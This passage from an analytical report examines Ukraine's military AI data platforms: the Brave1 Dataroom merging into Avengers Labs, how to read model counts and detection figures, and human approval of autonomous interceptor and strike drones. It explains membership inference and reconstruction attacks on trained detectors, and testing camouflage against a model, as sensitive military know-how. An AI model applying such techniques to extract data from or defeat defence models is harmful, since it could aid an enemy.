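The rule covers the frames, but a trained model can retain traces of them. A model often does slightly better on its training examples than on similar new ones. For instance, it might give the right label a probability of 99 per cent on a frame from the training set and 80 per cent on a comparable new frame. Someone who has both the model and a frame can use this difference to estimate whether the frame was in the training set, a technique known as membership inference.

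Membership inference is of limited use to an enemy because the enemy must already have the frame. Reconstruction is more worrying. An attacker starts with an image of random pixels and changes the pixels, rather than the model's weights, until the model reacts as it would to a training example. This usually produces a blurred, generic tank. Recognisable pieces of real images are more likely to emerge if the training set was small or contained the same unusual image many times.

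A model's size limits how much of its training data it can store. If a detector that fits on a drone has 5 million weights of one byte each, it has one byte for every frame in Avengers Labs, while even a small compressed photograph takes up thousands of bytes. Such a model could not store the whole collection, though it could keep traces of a few rare or repeated frames. A large model that runs on a server can store more.

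Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and adding random noise to each weight update. The noise limits how much any single frame can influence the finished model, but it usually makes the model less accurate. The platform's operators could also check each model for traces of the training data before letting developers take it off the platform.

Asters mentions no requirement of this kind in the resolution. Under the closest provision, AI models developed in the project count as military goods, and the Ministry of Defence needs a permit from the State Export Control Service to export them. Officials could examine a model at that point, but the provision does not require them to check for retained data. It is unclear whether a British company needs the same permit to take home its own model after training it in Avengers Labs. The confidentiality clauses in individual licences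 may deal with the matter.

Keeping the data in a controlled environment makes the collection much harder to steal, but it cannot guarantee that no one will learn about the data from a model trained there. Even without learning anything about the data, an enemy who obtains the model can test camouflage against it until the model fails to detect it. Компьютерное Обозрение therefore goes too far when it writes that the controlled environment lets Ukraine involve foreign developers without risk of a leak.

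### The merger of November 2026

Brave1 announced on 26 November that the Dataroom would merge with Avengers Labs. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026), Avengers Labs is to become the main environment for training and testing AI for Ukraine's defence forces. Avengers Labs would therefore in effect absorb the older Dataroom, although the Ministry of Defence described the merger as combining two environments.

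Компьютерное Обозрение reports that the ministry brought the data and technical tools together so that developers could improve military models faster. Detecting and intercepting Shahed-type drones remains a priority. The ministry also promised developers wider access to data and to tools for checking their models. More foreign partners could join under existing and future agreements between governments, again without taking the data out.

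The merger makes sense for companies that build interceptors, because before it, a developer who wanted both the Dataroom's thermal images of Shaheds and the broader Avengers collection had to use two platforms and go through two admission procedures. The ministry could also use a shared platform to compare all the models on one test set under the same conditions, though it has not announced such a test set.

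It is unclear from the announcement how the merger will affect companies already in the Dataroom. Participants in Avengers Labs must meet the criteria of Resolution No. 310 and have a licence from the ministry, whereas the Dataroom had its own security check. Dataroom users may have to apply again, or the ministry may transfer them. Foreign partners could gain access to the Dataroom's images, which had been reserved for Ukrainian developers. Neither LB.ua nor Компьютерное Обозрение gives a date for completing the merger.

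Компьютерное Обозрение does not mention Palantir in its account of the ministry's plans. If the Dataroom's images and users move to software written by the ministry's own engineers, Ukraine will depend less on the American company for this work, and Palantir's access to the data will be less of a concern. But the ministry could also keep Palantir's tools and connect them to Avengers Labs, in which case the merger would give them access to a much larger collection.

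## What developers have done with the data, and what the figures show

Along with news of the merger, Компьютерное Обозрение reported on 27 November 2026 that more than 130 companies had joined the Dataroom and developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets. These figures measure activity in the Dataroom. There is much less public evidence on whether its models have helped bring down more drones.

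### Companies and models

Fedorov had said on 12 May, after he and Zelenskyy met Alex Karp in Kyiv, that over 100 companies were training more than 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets in difficult conditions (razomua.media, *Palantir in Kyiv*). On 11 June, the ministry still put the number of companies at over 100, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (Hubina, 2026), but it did not update the number of models.

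Between May and November, the number of companies grew by roughly 30 per cent and the number of models more than twelvefold. The average rose from less than one model per company to almost eight.

Neither the ministry nor Brave1 has published a definition of a "model", so the two counts may not be comparable. A company that trains one detector for daylight and another for thermal cameras, and saves five versions of each, could report one model, two or ten. Fedorov also spoke of models that companies were then training, whereas the November figure covers models they had developed, which could include abandoned ones. Some of the growth is probably real, since the Avengers team had already found that several small models worked better than a single large one. Neither count measures how many of the models have flown on a drone.

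### What named companies have built

No company appears to have said publicly that it trained a model in the Dataroom. A company might keep quiet because it agreed to confidentiality, or because naming its training data would give Russia a hint about what its software recognises. Two makers of interceptor drones, SkyFall and MaXon Systems, have described AI products of the kind the Dataroom is meant to support, but neither product has a known connection to it.

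SkyFall demonstrated its P1-SUN interceptor in a forest in central Ukraine, according to DroneXL (2026), which retells a New York Times report. A pilot flew the interceptor towards a replica Shahed, and the software spotted the replica long before the pilot could have. The pilot told the software to follow it, let go of the controls and pressed a button to approve the final strike.

SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real Shahed interceptions. DroneXL does not report where the videos came from, but SkyFall's interceptors have made thousands of interceptions, so the company may have had plenty of its own. SkyFall dates its first AI-assisted strikes to November 2025, two months before the Dataroom opened. The Dataroom therefore cannot have contributed to those strikes, though it may have contributed to later versions of the software. As of June, SkyFall reported dozens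 of AI-assisted strikes among thousands of interceptions, a few per cent at most.

The widely repeated figure of 95 per cent refers to MaXon's interceptor. Fedorov announced on 8 June that a member of Brave1 had automated 95 per cent of the interception of a Shahed. He did not name the company, but Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media identified it and interviewed its chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev.

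*Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the 95 per cent as a share of the full interception cycle, from launching the drone to destroying the target. It is not a success rate, because a system could carry out 95 per cent of the steps by itself and still miss half of its targets. Defence Blog describes the same test, in the Kharkiv region, as showing "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor corrections. That could mean something different, for example that 18 or 19 out of 20 interceptions needed no help. Neither account gives the number of attempts or misses.

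Two unrelated figures of 95 per cent add to the confusion. The government aims to intercept 95 per cent of aerial targets. Separately, DroneXL (2026) reports that Merops, an interceptor from a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, hits its target 95 per cent of the time once a pilot has guided it to within sight of the target.

Solntsev claimed "several" confirmed kills for MaXon's system. By comparison, interceptor drones of all kinds destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May, according to the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi (in a report linked from UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*).

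Images from the Dataroom could most obviously improve the part of MaXon's system that finds the Shahed on the final approach, but that software comes from a Dutch partner that MaXon has not named. The partner could not have applied to the Dataroom itself because it is a foreign company, although MaXon might have tested or retrained the software there. The ministry credits Brave1 with helping the developer get from prototype to combat in less than a year, but that help may not have included data. Brave1 took part in a funding round for MaXon, according to Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026).

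### Training, frontline use and results

Government announcements tend not to distinguish between the number of models that companies have trained in the Dataroom, the AI that Ukrainian forces use, and the improvement that the Dataroom has brought about. The ministry's June announcement about the Dataroom, for instance, also lists AI systems at the front and ends with the 95 per cent claim, so a reader could easily conclude that the Dataroom produced all of it.

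| Published claim | What it describes | Known link to the Dataroom |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 models from more than 130 companies | Models trained | Direct |
| "Dozens of systems" on the front line | AI in use | None stated |
| 95 per cent of an interception automated | AI in use, after a combat test | None stated, though the developer belongs to Brave1 |
| 70 per cent of targets detected in over 100,000 video streams a month | AI in use (Avengers) | None: the system learned from the Avengers dataset |

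No published result shows that the Dataroom has improved military AI. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that real-world data make target recognition significantly more accurate, shorten reaction times and make autonomous interceptors more effective. This is plausible, but the ministry gives no measurements.

Its list of frontline uses extends well beyond the aerial targets shown in the Dataroom's known image collection. AI helps to guide drones, navigate without satellite signals, process intelligence, find concealed equipment and soldiers, control automated firing positions and forecast what Russian forces will do. Pictures of Shaheds would not help with most of these tasks. The forecasting takes place in DELTA, for example, and a program that looks for soldiers under trees needs pictures taken from above.

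Brave1 could check whether training in the Dataroom improves a model's recognition by testing the model before and after on the same images, none of which it had seen in training. To find out whether any improvement matters in combat, Ukraine's forces would have to compare how often launches end in a kill with the old and new software, against similar targets and in similar weather. They may well have done so in secret.

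### What a 70 per cent detection rate leaves out

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has published more specific figures for Avengers than for any of its other AI systems. In August 2026, it wrote that Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone video streams each month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night.

The percentage has not changed since 2025, when it referred to enemy equipment in video, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. The article also cites an earlier ministry figure of more than 50,000 streams a month, so the workload appears to have doubled. Detection could have improved even though the percentage is the same. "All enemy targets" presumably includes infantry, who are smaller and easier to hide than vehicles, and detection at night was still in development in 2025. Or the ministry may simply have repeated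 the old number.

Both statements suggest that the 70 per cent is recall, which reflects missed targets but not false alarms. The ministry has not published the precision, so there is no way to tell how far an operator can trust an alert. Suppose drones send in 100,000 frames, of which 1,000 contain a target. A model finds 700 of those, but it also raises false alarms on some of the other 99,000 frames.

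| | False alarms on 1% of empty frames | False alarms on 0.1% of empty frames |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 700 | 700 |
| Targets missed | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Total alerts | 1,690 | 799 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 41% | 88% |

The detection rate is 70 per cent in both columns, but most of the first model's alerts are false because empty frames are 99 times as common as frames with a target. Overall accuracy would not show this either, since the first model is correct on 98.7 per cent of frames and a model that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99 per cent.

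An error in a single frame matters less in real video, because a tank usually stays in view for many frames. A system that misses the tank once has more chances to find it, and it can ignore an alarm that appears in only one frame. But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, since a net that hides the tank in one frame will probably still hide it a second later.

The 70 per cent also depends on the people who marked the targets in the test video, since recall is calculated from their count. If a vehicle is so well hidden that none of them notices it, it does not count as a miss. Recall in a test can therefore be higher than the share of targets the system would find on the battlefield.

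The consequences of an error depend on what happens after an alert. In DELTA, a person looks at the object and classifies it, so a false alarm wastes a few seconds. An interceptor drone that chases a bird is wasted, and each one costs about 1,000 dollars for a P1-SUN or 3,500 dollars for MaXon's. A strike drone that acts on a false alarm nobody has checked may kill someone.

### Whether more data make better models

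Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press in March, before the Dataroom's first counts were published, differed on how much the amount of data matters. An AI expert who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard and goes by "Walrus" said that the difficulty is getting enough labelled, cleaned data rather than enough raw footage, and that this and training are always the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. In Walrus's experience, the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model.

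Bad labels in the training data lead the model to learn the wrong thing, and bad labels in the test data distort its results. If annotators overlooked 50 drones in the test images, a model that found all 50 would seem to have raised 50 false alarms, and its developers might make it worse by trying to eliminate these supposed errors.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity. His company trained its AI on "millions" of videos, and he attributes its effectiveness to "a lot of data and consistent high-quality training". The second part of that explanation is fairly close to Walrus's view, but they disagree about whether quantity or quality is scarcer. The answer may depend on how much data a company already has. A firm with millions of videos will gain most from better labels, while one with a few hundred needs more examples. SkyFall's view is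 closer to Hipp's. It told The New York Times that it could never fly enough decoys to train its system fully.

Others doubted that a large general collection is worth much until a developer has chosen a problem to solve. "Jack", the National Guard developer who wants separate training for night and day, pointed out that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different task from tracking a small quadcopter 200 metres away. Brian Streem heads Vermeer, a company whose drones navigate by comparing the terrain below with stored images. He said AI engineers given this "magical data" would first ask what they were supposed to do with it. In his view, the data are only as good as the model and the engineering around them.

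The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, took a similar view of drone software in general. Machine learning is easier to put on drones when the task is specific and predictable, such as recognising an image or homing in on a target. People still have to adapt and retrain a model for a new or complex environment.

In this light, the Dataroom's narrow first subject looks sensible, because its developers share one well-defined problem and images of Shaheds are directly relevant to it. The data also have to be recent. Older footage would not show, for example, the rear-facing infrared spotlights that, according to DroneXL, Russia has fitted to drones to blind thermal cameras. Deborah Fairlamb, founder of the investment firm Green Flag Ventures, told Euromaidan Press that constant updating is Ukraine's real advantage. Her firm has invested in MaXon, so she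 stands to gain if such companies succeed, but her argument does not depend on that.

### Who decides to attack

Officials call the new interceptors autonomous but say a person still decides to attack. In the ministry's account of MaXon's system, the operator follows targets in real time, selects one and gives the command. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, identifies the target and destroys it. SkyFall's interceptor also locks on only after an operator confirms the target, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026).

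MaXon's operator selects the target on a radar display. The operator may therefore approve the attack based only on a moving dot, and rely on the software to determine whether it is a Shahed. The ministry does not say whether the operator sees the camera image or can call off the attack before the interceptor hits.

There is also pressure to shorten the time people have to approve an interception. Russia's faster drones can cut the time that Ukraine's mobile fire groups have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. In six seconds, a person has little time to reconsider and can do little more than agree. SkyFall is already testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. DroneXL notes that nobody has said on the record what will happen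 to human approval when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can approve interceptions.

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field strike drones that can select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The ministry's description of Avengers Labs is less definite. One of the two common uses it describes is a drone that finds a target unaided and then follows its "mission logic".

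At least one developer says that Ukrainian drones have already gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters were set to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, which describes a one-off test well before the Dataroom opened.

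Macaulay cites two academic warnings about this kind of autonomy. Oxford professor Mariarosaria Taddeo calls AI a "fragile technology" and says that mishandling the chain of responsibility for autonomous strikes could have "catastrophic" consequences. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worries that errors and "inadvertent escalation" become more likely as machines take over more of the targeting.

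Karp responded to such worries in his interview with UNITED24 Media by saying that people must be able to stop the system up to the last moment. This would help with Konaev's concern if the operator has the time and information to notice a mistake. But the power to stop an attack is a weaker safeguard than a duty to approve it, because an attack that doesn't need approval goes ahead if the operator is distracted. The operator also needs a working radio link to stop a drone, and jamming may have cut it. A stop button also doesn't settle Taddeo's question of who is responsible when the operator could have pressed it and did not.

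Shooting down drones and attacking infantry raise different questions, even if the software is similar. A Shahed has nobody on board, and one that gets through may kill people in the city it is heading for. If the software mistakes a bird for a Shahed, the usual loss is one interceptor. The serious risks are hitting a crewed aircraft and dropping debris, and commanders can reduce both by limiting where and when interceptors fly. The case for letting software act quickly against drones is therefore fairly strong.

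When the targets are people, a false alarm can kill someone. The laws of war protect civilians, medics, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, so whether a soldier is a lawful target can change from one moment to the next. A detector that has learned to label a shape as "infantry" has not learned these distinctions. Even telling the two sides apart is hard. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake persuaded those involved that a person had to make the final decision, more for safety than for ethical reasons.

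DroneXL, by contrast, describes human confirmation as now an ethical choice rather than a technical requirement. A drone can indeed attack without it, but the same article acknowledges that cameras cannot reliably distinguish friendly from enemy soldiers, which is a practical reason to keep a person involved. In SkyFall's tests, team members walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and the software located one of them and waited for the pilot's order. This showed that the software could find a person, but did not show that it could recognise an enemy.

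Peter Asaro, vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, raises an objection that would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he argues that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed".

After the merger, a company could train models for both purposes on one platform. The ministry's published admission criteria for Avengers Labs do not distinguish between models that detect drones and models that detect people.
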